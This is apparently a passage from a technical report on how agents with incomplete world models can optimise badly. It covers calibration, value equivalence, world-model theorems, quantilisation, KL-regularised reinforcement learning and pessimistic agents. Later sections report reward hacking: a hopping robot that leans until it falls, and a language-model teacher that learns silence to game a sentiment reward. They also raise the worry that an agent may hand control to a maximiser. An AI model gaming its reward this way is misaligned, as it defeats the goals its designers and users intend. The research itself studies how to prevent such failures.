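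The dose example partly supports him. When the grower gives the line and the curve equal probability, she is in effect maximising 10 + 3.5x − 0.5x², which is a third model and also wrong. Her doubts do make an important difference, because the line rises forever, but her average eventually turns down if she gives the curve any probability at all. At a probability of 1%, however, it peaks at a dose of about 150. If her spreader could apply that much, she would expect a profit of about 237 but lose about 22,000.

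Demski considers the argument that an agent can do no better than maximise expected value once it has stated its uncertainty as well as it can. He accepts this if the probabilities are objectively right, or if they exactly express what the agent believes. But an embedded agent is too small to hold the right probabilities for its whole world, and the probabilities that designers put into a machine only approximate anyone's beliefs. The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning depend on realisability. Without it, an agent's beliefs may never settle, as in the example of the coin that seemed biased first one way and then the other.

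### Checking estimates against results

Demski thinks calibration does more than Bayesian updating to prevent predictable disappointment. An agent is calibrated if the options it values at 5 are worth 5 on average, and likewise for every other estimate. A calibrated learner compares its past estimates with the results and corrects any consistent error. In Demski's example, options that an agent rates above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. The agent lowers its estimates of them and then prefers options rated about 0.989.

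This could help the grower who has ten familiar and ten novel seed varieties and underestimated her errors for the novel ones. Bayesian updating can't correct her mistake, because she gave no probability to larger errors. But if she plants enough varieties and keeps records, she will find that varieties she expected to earn about 2.4 earn about 0.5, while those she expected to earn about 1.1 earn about 0.6. She should therefore stop favouring the highest estimates. She could do even better by keeping separate records for the two kinds, since familiar varieties that she expects to earn 1.1 do earn 1.1.

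A commenter asked why overestimates matter if the option with the highest score is still the best. Demski replied that correcting the scores can change their order, as it does for the grower. Another reply pointed out that even when the order would stay the same, wrong estimates can spoil an earlier decision, such as whether to pay to keep some options open.

Calibration relies on past results, so it can't correct kinds of estimates the agent has rarely made. If the grower suddenly tests a thousand varieties, her highest estimates will be far above any in her records. Demski therefore concludes that calibration largely deals with regressional failure but not with extremal failure, where optimisation leads to unfamiliar conditions. He also thinks adversarial failure calls for some randomness in the agent's choices, which ordinary maximisation of expected value doesn't provide.

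### Outvoting the true goal

An agent could spread its probability widely, so that the true goal is unlikely to be given too little. Demski objects that a goal's probability only sets how much the agent will trade it off against the other goals, and doesn't guarantee it a share of the agent's effort. Suppose an agent gives ten possible goals equal probability, and each goal scores plans from 0 to 1. One plan scores 0.89 by every goal. Another scores 1 by nine of them and 0 by the tenth. The agent chooses the second plan because its average is 0.90, but if the tenth goal is the true one, the plan's true score is 0. Demski roughly estimates that, in the worst case, a goal needs a probability above one half to be sure of any consideration.

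Armstrong replied that this holds only if true value is roughly proportional to resources. If people lose a great deal when some key feature disappears, the agent has a strong reason to preserve it. In the example, if the second plan scored −5 instead of 0 on the tenth goal, its average would fall to 0.40 and the agent would choose the first plan. Armstrong's reply works here only because the agent's version of the tenth goal includes the steep loss. A mistaken goal with equally steep losses could block good plans in the same way.

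Demski accepts that his worst case is too pessimistic, because goals that fit the same evidence will tend to agree. But in the comments on his essay, he argues that they agree mostly about familiar plans, and that there are many more unfamiliar ones. The plan with the highest average score is therefore likely to be an unfamiliar one that scores extremely high on most of the goals and very low on a few.

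Another commenter thought the agent would avoid this by asking questions. If a plan scored very badly under even one plausible goal, the agent would gain a lot by checking with its overseer first. The true goal would not need to be on the agent's list, as long as some goal on the list gave a very low score to every plan that was unacceptable under the true goal. Demski agreed that this describes moderately intelligent systems, but expected that an agent would eventually find that further questions were not worth asking, or that no available evidence could distinguish between the remaining goals. It would then maximise their average as hard as it could.

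Demski mentioned that, instead of averaging the scores, an agent could raise each score to the power of that goal's probability and multiply the results. The second plan would then score zero overall, and the agent would choose the first. He suspected that this rule has other problems. One is that a plan that scores zero on any goal would score zero overall, even if that goal had a probability of only one in a million.

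Using several measures can also help when they share a cause. A commenter argued that an action that serves the goal will tend to raise every measure linked to it, whereas a trick usually raises only one. If a school judges teachers by marks, attendance and later exam results, good teaching may improve all three, but altering the marks improves only the marks. Demski's counterexample was an agent that thinks it equally likely that it wants paperclips or staples. It has no reason to make both, and an object that serves as both may be too inefficient to be worth making.

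By the end of the exchange, Armstrong and Demski were close to agreement. Armstrong accepted that the true goal must be among the agent's hypotheses. He proposed to ensure this by defining people's preferences as the output of a fixed procedure, so that the hypotheses would necessarily include them. Demski preferred methods that don't assume people have an exact goal at all. Both thought that representing uncertainty reduces the problem, but neither was sure that doing so could eliminate it.

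### Why the ideal beliefs are out of reach

The *AISC team report* gives two reasons why an agent can't have the ideal beliefs used in Demski's proof. Calculating them may take too much computation, and the right starting probabilities are very hard to specify. These probabilities matter most for the options an optimiser tends to pick, because those are usually far from the options the designers have data on.

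An agent with imperfect beliefs maximises an estimate of expected value, which is a proxy for the expected value it would calculate with ideal beliefs. The team calls this a "second-level Goodhart's law". The agent could also assign probabilities to the ways its beliefs might be wrong, but those probabilities would be imperfect too, which creates a third level. The team doubts that further levels help, because an agent that could improve its beliefs by thinking about their faults should have done so when it first formed them.

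One of the team's examples shows how much an agent needs to know about its errors. In a simplified version, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each estimate is either exact, 1 too high or 1 too low. An option estimated at 0.95 or 1.95 is worth 0.95, but one estimated at 1.05 is worth only 0.05, because the error must have been +1. An agent that knows this pattern can choose perfectly, but one that knows only the average size of its errors can't tell that an estimate of 0.95 indicates a much better option than an estimate of 1.05.

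### Possibilities that nobody has conceived

So far, the agent has divided its probability among possibilities somebody has listed. Armstrong admitted that people may be uncertain about their goals in ways they can't yet imagine, and that an AI system's model might not include this uncertainty. People may be uncertain about facts in the same way. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give the example of Columbus, who could consider reaching India, turning back or sinking, but not finding a continent he had never heard of.

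Ordinary Bayesian updating can't add such a discovery to the list of possibilities. Karni and Vierø propose that the probabilities of the old possibilities should all shrink by the same proportion to make room for the new one. Suppose the grower gives a good harvest a probability of 50%, an ordinary one 40% and a failed one 10%. She then learns of a disease that would ruin her soil, and gives it 20%. The other three fall to 40%, 32% and 8%, which keeps their ratio at 5 to 4 to 1. If she later rules out the disease, ordinary updating restores the original probabilities, which is why the rule is called "reverse Bayesianism". Karni and Vierø derive it from axioms. The main axiom is that a discovery should not change her preferences between acts that differ only in the circumstances she already knew about.

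The rule doesn't specify that she should give the disease a probability of 20%. Karni and Vierø answer that standard Bayesian theory doesn't supply starting probabilities either. This is a fair defence of the rule's consistency, but an agent that must choose a dose still needs that probability. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, show that if the results of different acts are independent, the agent needs only the probability of each newly discovered result to calculate the probabilities of all the combinations. They note that independence fails when results share a cause. For example, the risks of catching HIV from needles and from sex both depend on how common the virus is.

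The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in 2021 that keeping the old ratios is not a general requirement of rationality. A new possibility can change what the existing evidence means. Suppose the grower thinks a seed merchant is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and that an honest merchant's seed fails 10% of the time and a dishonest merchant's 90%. His seed fails, so she is 90% sure that he is dishonest. She then hears for the first time of a fungus that kills any seed, and thinks there was an even chance that her field had it. She should now be only 63% sure that he is dishonest. A defender of the rule could say that her old beliefs were really about fields without the fungus, where the ratio is still 9 to 1. But she had never heard of the fungus, so it is unclear whether her old beliefs included that restriction.

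An agent can also reserve some probability for unknown outcomes before discovering any. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) adds a "none of the above" outcome to the agent's list, with its own probability and value. The value can reflect fear of the unknown or excitement about it. With two medicines and two known results, success and failure, this gives nine possible states of the world instead of four. A discovery can shrink the reserved probability, as when explorers filled in the map of the Earth, or increase it, as when the structure of DNA raised new questions.

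A reserve of this kind affects a choice only if the agent thinks some options are more likely than others to bring surprises. Suppose the grower is choosing between doses of 1.5 and 10, for which her line predicts 14.5 and 40. She values an unforeseen outcome at −60. If she gives it a probability of 2% at both doses, the averages are about 13 and 38, so she still applies 10. With the smaller dose kept at 2%, she chooses it only if she thinks the chance of a surprise at 10 is above 27%. Karni and Vierø's theory allows the two probabilities to differ but doesn't determine by how much, and she can't work that out from her results at small doses. She might get a rough figure from how often her forecasts failed when she tried something far outside her usual practice.

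## When is an incomplete model good enough?

As the grower's straight line showed for small doses, a model can get the amounts wrong and still lead to the right choice.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) made this idea precise in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Many planners repeat a calculation called a Bellman update. For each state, the planner adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the states that might come next. A world model is value equivalent to the true one if it gives the same results in these updates for every policy the agent will consider and every function it will use to score states.

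Suppose the grower is choosing between wheat and barley. Wheat earns 0 in half of all years and 30 in the other half, which averages 15. Barley earns 13 in nine years out of ten and 3 in the tenth, which averages 12. Her model is right about barley but predicts that wheat earns exactly 15 every year. This prediction is wrong every year, but it equals wheat's true average, so she correctly plants wheat to maximise her average profit.

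Now suppose she has a debt and will lose the farm unless she earns at least 10 this year. Her model gives wheat a 100% chance of saving the farm and barley a 90% chance, so she plants wheat again, but wheat's real chance is 50%. Her model is value equivalent to the truth when she scores harvests by profit, but not when she scores them by whether they save the farm. *VPFlow* (2026), a planning method for agents that must reach particular goals, therefore defines equivalence relative to a goal.

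Grimm and colleagues prove that the more policies and scoring functions a model has to work for, the fewer models qualify, until only the true one is left. Suppose wheat can earn only 0, 15 or 30, with an average of 15. Infinitely many models get that average right, since they only have to make 0 and 30 equally likely, but only the true model also gets the chance of saving the farm right.

Tolerating prediction errors that don't affect the Bellman updates helps most when a model is small. Grimm and colleagues limited the capacity of models for simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They trained some models to predict the next state as accurately as possible and others to get the Bellman updates right. Agents generally did better with the models trained to get the updates right, especially when capacity was very limited.

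*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that a model give each policy its true value. Such a model can be wrong about anything that doesn't affect those values, and its best policy is also the best in reality. But the requirement covers every policy that picks a fixed action in each state. If the best policy is left out, the model may undervalue it, and the agent will then choose a worse one. An agent can't simply check the model's value for every policy, because if it already knew all the true values it would not need a model.

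MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and Atari games, learns its model in roughly this way. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that the learned model is not value equivalent. The model's errors grew quickly as it predicted further ahead, even for MuZero's own policy, and it evaluated unfamiliar policies poorly. MuZero still plays Go and chess at a superhuman level, so its model is good enough for the searches it carries out. The finding matters more for an agent that searches harder to find a very different policy.

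### Which errors matter?

*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) measured how much the location of an error matters. In its simulated world, an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each state. Six, such as the positions of the agent and the key, affect which action is best, and the other six describe irrelevant things such as a colour and some wandering objects.

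Wang and colleagues started with the true rules of this world and added random errors to the predictions. When only the irrelevant numbers had errors, the agent succeeded in 97% of attempts, as often as with a perfect model. It succeeded in 37% with another model that also got the relevant numbers wrong, although the two models' total errors were within 1% of each other. Across 55 models, error in the relevant numbers predicted success well, while total error was only weakly related to success.

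This contrast is partly built in, because the planner never looked at the irrelevant numbers. Stronger evidence is that the ranking of the models reversed when Wang and colleagues changed the task so that the colour determined which of two goals was safe. They also tried to estimate from a learned model which numbers mattered, without using their own knowledge of the world, but this failed. So although an agent can safely ignore a great deal, it may need a better model to work out which details it can ignore.

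### When a simpler model decides better

An agent with little data can do better with a simpler model, even if a richer one is closer to the truth. Statisticians explain this with the bias-variance trade-off. Apart from unavoidable noise, a model's expected squared error is its squared bias plus its variance. The bias remains however much data the model gets, while the variance is how much its estimates change from one data set to another. Simpler models tend to have more bias and less variance.

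Suppose extra fertiliser would add 1 to the profit from the grower's sandy field and 3 to the profit from her clay field. She tests it once on each field, with random errors of standard deviation 4. If she treats the fields separately, her estimates have no bias and a variance of 16. If she uses the average of the two results for both fields, the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 8, so the mean squared error falls from 16 to 9. If she then fertilises each field whose estimate is positive, she gains 3.04 on average with the pooled estimate, compared with 2.92 with the separate estimates.

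With ten tests on each field, the separate estimates become more accurate than the pooled one, with a squared error of 1.6 against 1.8. But the pooled estimate still leads to better decisions, with a gain of 3.95 against 3.76, because both fields should get the fertiliser and the difference between them doesn't affect her best choice. If fertiliser instead reduced the sandy field's profit by 1, she would do better to treat the fields separately once she had enough data.

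Gigerenzer, who popularised the study of the 1/N rule for investments, argues that people's rules of thumb often work for this reason. In *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?*, Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) tested a rule called "take the best" on 20 sets of real data, with questions such as which of two schools has the higher dropout rate. The rule checks clues one at a time, starting with the most reliable, and uses the first one that differs between the schools to decide. On the data used to set up the methods, take the best was right 75% of the time and multiple regression, which weighs all the clues together, 77%. On new data, take the best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%.

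Ordinary regression is a weak benchmark, however, because it does nothing to prevent overfitting. *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) showed that a form of regression turns into rules like take-the-best when its prior is extremely strong. Priors of intermediate strength did best in the paper's tests. This suggests that giving uncertain information less weight is better than ignoring it, at least for an agent that can do the computation.

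### Does a good controller need a model?

Conant and Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator is a model of the system it regulates. Their claim, which comes from cybernetics (the study of control systems), seems to leave little room for incomplete models.

Their proof shows much less than this. A regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. The regulator is good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby show that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state, and they interpret this pattern of responses as a model. But the response could be the same for every state. If leaving a switch on worked best, a switch stuck on would count as a model of the system.

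John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. He repairs the theorem by making the regulator decide what to remember before it knows which task it will face. Suppose the grower studies weather records in winter to estimate the chance of a dry summer. If she will only have to decide whether to buy a pump that pays off when this chance is above 30%, she can write down "above" or "below" and forget the rest. If the price of the pump might change, the threshold could be any percentage, so she has to write down the chance itself.

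Wentworth proves that if the possible tasks are varied enough, the smallest sufficient memory contains exactly the probabilities that a Bayesian would give to the system's states after seeing the data. These probabilities are a model in the ordinary sense, although they are only as accurate as the data and the prior they are based on.

### What broad competence requires

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) vary the conditions instead of the task. Their agent has one goal and must keep choosing well when its environment changes, like a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all taken a new drug. The agent knows what has changed but can't retrain. Richens and Everitt prove that, except in finely balanced cases, an observer who sees the best decisions under a large enough set of changes can work out what causes what among all the variables that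 affect the goal, and with what probabilities.

The observer looks for the points where decisions change. Suppose treatment is worth 1 if a patient is ill and −1 if not, and 80% of patients are ill. A doctor then learns that a randomly chosen fraction q of all patients has been cured. Treating a patient is still worthwhile if 0.8 × (1 − q) is more than one half, so the doctor stops when q passes 0.375. An observer who sees only that the doctor stops at 0.375 can calculate that 80% of patients were originally ill.

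Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best, the errors in the recovered model are at most roughly proportional to the shortfall, though the model may miss weak causes. They also prove the converse, that a slightly wrong causal model is enough for decisions only slightly worse than the best. But they assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the rest of the environment, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis, so their results don't cover long plans in which small errors build up.

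Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do cover long plans. Their agent can pursue any goal made up of at most n subgoals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. Its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the probability that an action leads from one particular state to another. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can estimate P with an error of at most

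√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

To do this, the observer gives the agent either-or goals. For example, the agent might choose between making an engine start at most k times in 100 attempts and making it start more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches shows roughly how often the engine starts.

The table gives the largest possible error, in percentage points, for an agent with δ = 0.1:

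| Subgoals (n) | If P is 50% | If P is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 23.6 | 4.7 |
| 101 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,001 | 2.4 | 0.5 |

An agent that can handle 101 subgoals must therefore have a fairly accurate model of common events. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent accounts for a 1% risk, because the model's possible error is larger than the risk. It also assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other, which excludes permanent damage such as the grower's ruined soil. Errors about rare risks and permanent damage did the most harm over long plans.

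Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent sees the full state of the world, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that don't. In experiments with a 20-state world, they recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. They also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next step doesn't need a world model.

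How much a model must contain therefore depends on the breadth of the agent's tasks. An agent with one narrow task in stable conditions can leave out almost everything, but one that pursues many long-range goals in changing conditions needs a nearly accurate model. If the Big World Hypothesis is right, no bounded agent can have such a model of its whole environment, so every bounded agent will fall short on some goals. The theorems don't show whether an agent will fall slightly short or do worse than if it had done nothing.

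### Good performance with a poor map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, gave an early example of an agent that did well at a narrow task with a poor model. They trained neural networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. A network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. But when they replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and when they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%. They also reconstructed the street map implied by the routes of another network, trained on random walks through the city. The map included physically impossible streets.

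Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found that the random-walk network did have an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy from the network's internal activity whether the taxi was there. The network made illegal turns because it lost track of its position, particularly when it had already made many turns and was still far from its destination. Strengthening its internal signal for the correct position raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

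The network trained on shortest routes had a poor map. Beckmann and colleagues' test of internal activity succeeded for only 12.7% of its intersections. This network was smaller than the one trained on random walks, but size doesn't explain the difference in their scores, because a network as large as the random-walk one scored only 17.1% after training on nearly shortest routes. Random walks cover more of the situations a driver could get into, so this result fits the theorems about breadth.

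Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, found a similar gap in physics. They trained a network to predict the orbits of planets, and its predictions were accurate even for solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a few examples of the gravitational forces behind the orbits. Its predictions of other forces followed a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

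Later work tests more directly whether accurate prediction helps agents act. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) trained language models to predict what they would observe next in text-based tasks. Some models trained on the true next observations and others on mismatched ones. The mismatched observations lowered prediction accuracy by 15% to 62%, but task success rates differed by at most 3 percentage points. Most of the benefit of this training therefore did not come from learning the consequences of actions correctly.

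Conversely, a system can have a good model and not act on it. *EnigmaForge* (2026) tests whether AI systems can reconstruct the facts of a small world from a story and take the right action. Claude Opus 5.5 came second at recovering facts, with a score of 0.92 out of 1. When nobody told it what the problem was, it succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-6 Astra. Success required every fact to be exactly right, so single mistakes may account for part of this gap.

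### Limiting what the agent can affect

Engineers usually build without a complete model, and they fit fuses, speed limiters and pressure relief valves to limit the damage a wrong prediction can do. From this engineering perspective, the failures in this report happen because the optimiser has far more freedom than a sensible designer would give it.

The dose example supports the engineers. For doses between 0 and 1.5, the true profit ranges from 10 to 13.75. A grower whose spreader holds 1.5 can lose at most 3.75 compared with the best dose available to her, however bad her model is. If the spreader holds 10, she can lose 64. In general, if the best and worst available options differ in true value by D, the agent can lose at most D, whatever model it uses. Limiting how far ahead a planner looks, as with the safe horizon, also reduces the harm its errors can do.

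This protection depends on the remaining options being tolerable, not on how few there are. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that a wrong model can misrank even a short list. Someone therefore has to know that the worst remaining option is acceptable, and their judgment can have the same gaps as the agent's model. For example, a limit of 1.5 protects the grower's grain profit, but not her fish if a dose of 1 kills them.

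A limit on each action may also fail to limit the total effect. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor reading indicated that the nose was too high. Each activation could move the stabiliser on the tail by only about 2.5 degrees, but the system could activate again after the pilots had corrected the movement. In two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019, false sensor readings activated the system repeatedly.

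Limits also exclude good options along with bad ones. The grower gives up only 0.25 by staying at 1.5, but a company that wants an AI system to run a supply chain or design experiments gains little from one that can hardly affect anything. Limits may also be less reliable for a capable planner than a safety valve is for a boiler, because the planner may find a way around them if its model gives a high value to what lies beyond.

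## Does optimising less hard help?

Designers can also make an agent rely less on its model without changing the model or the agent's options, for example by having it plan fewer steps ahead. An old version of this idea is satisficing, Simon's term for taking an option that seems good enough.

An agent that satisfices, or settles for a good enough option, still needs its model to judge which options are good enough. Suppose the grower with the larger spreader wants a profit of at least 13. Her straight-line model predicts that every dose from 1 to 10 will earn that much. If she considers doses in order from 0 upwards, she stops at 1 and earns 13. If she instead picks at random from the doses that her model predicts are good enough, she earns −5 on average. Satisficing helps her only if she reaches the safe doses first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), a summary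 of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, adds that a satisficing agent might build another agent that maximises, because maximising is an effective way to reach a target.

### Choosing at random from the better options

Taylor (2016) proposed quantilisation as a more exact version of satisficing. The agent starts from a trusted probability distribution over its options, such as how likely a sensible person would be to choose each one. It sorts the options by estimated value, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random. If q is 100%, the agent imitates the person. As q shrinks towards zero, the agent's choice approaches the highest-ranked option the person might ever choose.

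The central lemma of *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) is that a quantilizer makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. Suppose that distribution describes a sensible person who would cause a disaster once in a million choices. With q at 1%, the agent causes it at most once in 10,000 choices, even if its model ranks the disaster first. Expected harm also rises by a factor of at most 1/q, and these limits hold even if nobody knows which options are harmful.

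*When to use quantilization* explains that, among all rules that make no option more than 1/q times as likely, quantilisation has the highest estimated value because it gives the top-ranked options as much probability as the limit allows. An agent that maximises its estimate minus a penalty for unusual options isn't protected by such a limit. It usually settles on a single option, and if that option leads to a disaster the estimate missed, the disaster happens every time.

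The results depend heavily on the trusted distribution. Suppose the grower uses her neighbours' doses as that distribution and ranks them by her straight line. The second column of results below assumes that one neighbour in 20 applies a dose of 10.

| Fraction kept (q) | Average profit if all neighbours apply between 0 and 3, evenly spread | Average profit if 5% of them apply 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 13.00 | 9.85 |
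| 50% | 13.75 | 7.37 |
| 10% | 13.27 | −18.4 |
| 5% | 13.14 | −50 |

With careful neighbours, she does better than by imitating them, and far better than by maximising. If one neighbour in 20 is reckless, any optimisation makes her worse off. The guarantee still holds, because a dose of 10 has become 20 times as likely, but that raises its probability from 5% to 100%. Demski and Garrabrant object that it is unclear where a trusted distribution would come from or how to choose q. They add that lowering q can seem to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

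The guarantee on harm also assumes that the model's hidden errors are all overestimates. Suppose the model leaves out a benefit of 1 from each of 99% of a person's choices, and a loss of 99 from each of the 1% it ranks highest. These cancel out on average for the person, but a quantiliser with q at 1% incurs the hidden loss of 99 every time. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and losses can both be unlimited, only plain imitation has any guarantee. If only the losses are limited, the best guarantee always comes from either imitating or optimising fully.

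Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards, using recordings of people playing. In one, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, so an ordinary optimiser leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers beat the optimisers on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q at 1%, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

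A smaller q may also gain less than it seems to. The *AISC team report* points out that when options vary in many ways, almost all of the top fraction lies close to the cut-off, so a quantiliser would nearly always pick an option that barely qualifies. For example, if options vary in 100 ways and value falls off equally in every direction from the best point, only about 0.003% of the qualifying options are less than nine tenths of the way from the best point to the cut-off.

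### Repeated choices

According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row, each of which a sensible person takes once in a thousand choices. If the choices are independent, the person causes the disaster once in a billion attempts. A quantiliser with q at 1% may take each action 100 times as often, or one time in ten. It would then cause the disaster once in a thousand attempts, which is a million times as often as the person.

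An agent can avoid this by quantilising once, over complete policies. The factor of 1/q then applies to its whole lifetime, but the agent can improve only a little on the trusted person at each step. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a method for Markov decision processes that takes little more computation than ordinary planning. The method treats harm as an unknown penalty added to the reward at each step, so the state must include any damage that builds up gradually.

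Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantiliser has no special reason to keep quantilising when it improves itself or builds new agents. In its summary, MIRI replies in part that a quantiliser will avoid handing over to a maximiser if its trusted distribution makes that very unlikely. The protection therefore depends on how likely the distribution makes such a handover, which few people have ever had the chance to carry out.

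### When the trusted person is only a model

In a related method, developers train a language model to imitate human writing, then train it further to earn reward while limiting its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original imitator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this can fail if the imitator is an ideal Bayesian.

Cohen and colleagues' proof concerns the first time some simple event happens. For every model of the person on the imitator's list, the list also contains a variant that behaves identically until the event and then pursues the agent's reward. If the variant's program is 20 bits longer, it starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. Data from before the event can't reduce that share, because both models make the same predictions until then. The agent can therefore switch to pursuing reward with about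 20 bits of divergence, even if the real person would never behave that way. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and they prove that this makes the limit rise extraordinarily slowly.

In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, a language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral. The researchers limited the total divergence in each conversation to 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With the 20-nat limit, the agent learned to say nothing so that the student would say nothing too. Most of the divergence came at the start, and staying silent then added almost none. With the 10-nat limit, the agent moved towards the same behaviour with moderate success. Another language model judged the original teacher better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85%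 with the 10-nat agent.

A limit of 10 nats roughly allows behaviour that the imitator would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. The agent had probably stayed close to the imitator while moving much further from the people being imitated.

### Planning for the worst case

A worst-case rule needs a set of models but no trusted person. Under maximin expected utility, the agent finds each option's lowest expected value across the models in the set, then picks the option whose lowest value is highest. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys decision rules for beliefs that a single prior cannot express. In Ellsberg's urn, a maximin agent prefers betting on red to betting on black, because there may be no black balls.

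The grower's choice now depends on which models she considers alongside her straight line. Every model in this table fits her measurements at doses of 0 and 1.

| Other models in her set | Dose chosen | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|
| The true curve, 10 + 4x − x² | 2 | 14 |
| A slight curve, 10 + 3.1x − 0.1x² | 10 | −50 |
| The true curve, and a model in which any untested dose kills the crop and earns nothing | 1 | 13 |

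With the first set, she finds the best dose however improbable she thinks the curve is. When she averaged the same two models and gave the curve a probability of 10%, she applied a dose of 10. But if the line were right, the dose she chooses with the first set would earn her 16 instead of 40. With the second set, even the worst case is too optimistic, and with the third, she never tries anything new.

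Robust decision processes apply maximin to long plans. The planner assumes that its probability for each next state could be wrong by up to some tolerance, and plans for the worst case within that tolerance. The tolerance matters more as the horizon grows, because small yearly errors add up, as they did for the grower's soil. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, object that the tolerance has to be right in every state, and that to learn it an agent would have to visit the disasters it is trying to avoid. They also cite experiments from 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

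Cohen and Hutter's agent ranks its world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then follows the policy whose worst result across those models is best. This discourages exploration, so the agent can also let a mentor choose the next action. It does this more often when the mentor seems likely to get much more reward than the agent would.

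"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has never happened before, unless its mentor causes it first. The agent judges its options by their worst case across a set of world models drawn from a longer list. For each event that is simple enough to compute, the list includes a model that matches the true one until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Evidence can't rule this model out before the event, because until then it predicts as well as the true model. As long as it is in the set, the worst case of causing the event is zero reward, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor.

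This protects against disasters that nobody thought to describe, but the agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. The risk of causing a given event is at most (1 − β)/(cw), where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is the twin's prior probability divided by w. If w is 1% and c is 0.1%, guaranteeing a risk of at most 1% requires a β of 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter reply that w would be higher if the agent first watched the mentor for a long time. The theorem also covers unprecedented good events, so the agent leaves most innovation to its mentor. In the long run it still does at least as well as the mentor, and asks for help less and less. For example, if a mentor tosses a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and ½, the agent learns to choose 1 more than half the time.

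Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar fix for imitation. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of its most plausible models of the person gives it, and uses any leftover probability to ask for help. If those models give an action probabilities of 10%, 5% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. With high probability, the imitator is never more likely than the real person to take any given action. Neither this imitator nor Cohen and Hutter's agent is practical to compute, and both proofs assume that the true model is among those considered.

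### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel designed infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical framework for cases where realisability fails, as Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP (2021). According to *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the framework builds on "imprecise probability", which uses sets of probability distributions instead of a single distribution.

An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis describes one complete environment. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of environments, with no probabilities inside the set. The agent plans as if an adversary called "Murphy" will pick the worst environment in it. The grower could adopt the hypothesis that any dose between 1 and 3 earns at least 13, and leave everything else open. This hypothesis is true, and it assures her of at least 13 without the formula for the curve. Similarly, a bounded agent could hold a true hypothesis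 about a world too large for it to describe.

Worst-case planning need not paralyse an agent, even though anyone might have a stroke in the next few seconds. The agent assumes the worst only about what a hypothesis leaves open, and a hypothesis can limit how likely a stroke is. The agent still assigns ordinary probabilities to its different hypotheses. A hypothesis that implies the agent is doomed whatever it does has no effect on its choice.

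The truth must still lie in at least one of the sets. If the grower wrongly believed that any dose between 1 and 5 earns at least 13, she might apply 5 and earn 5. Sets make realisability much easier to satisfy, but the agent still has to choose sets wide enough to include the truth and narrow enough to be useful.

### A robot planner that exploited its reward

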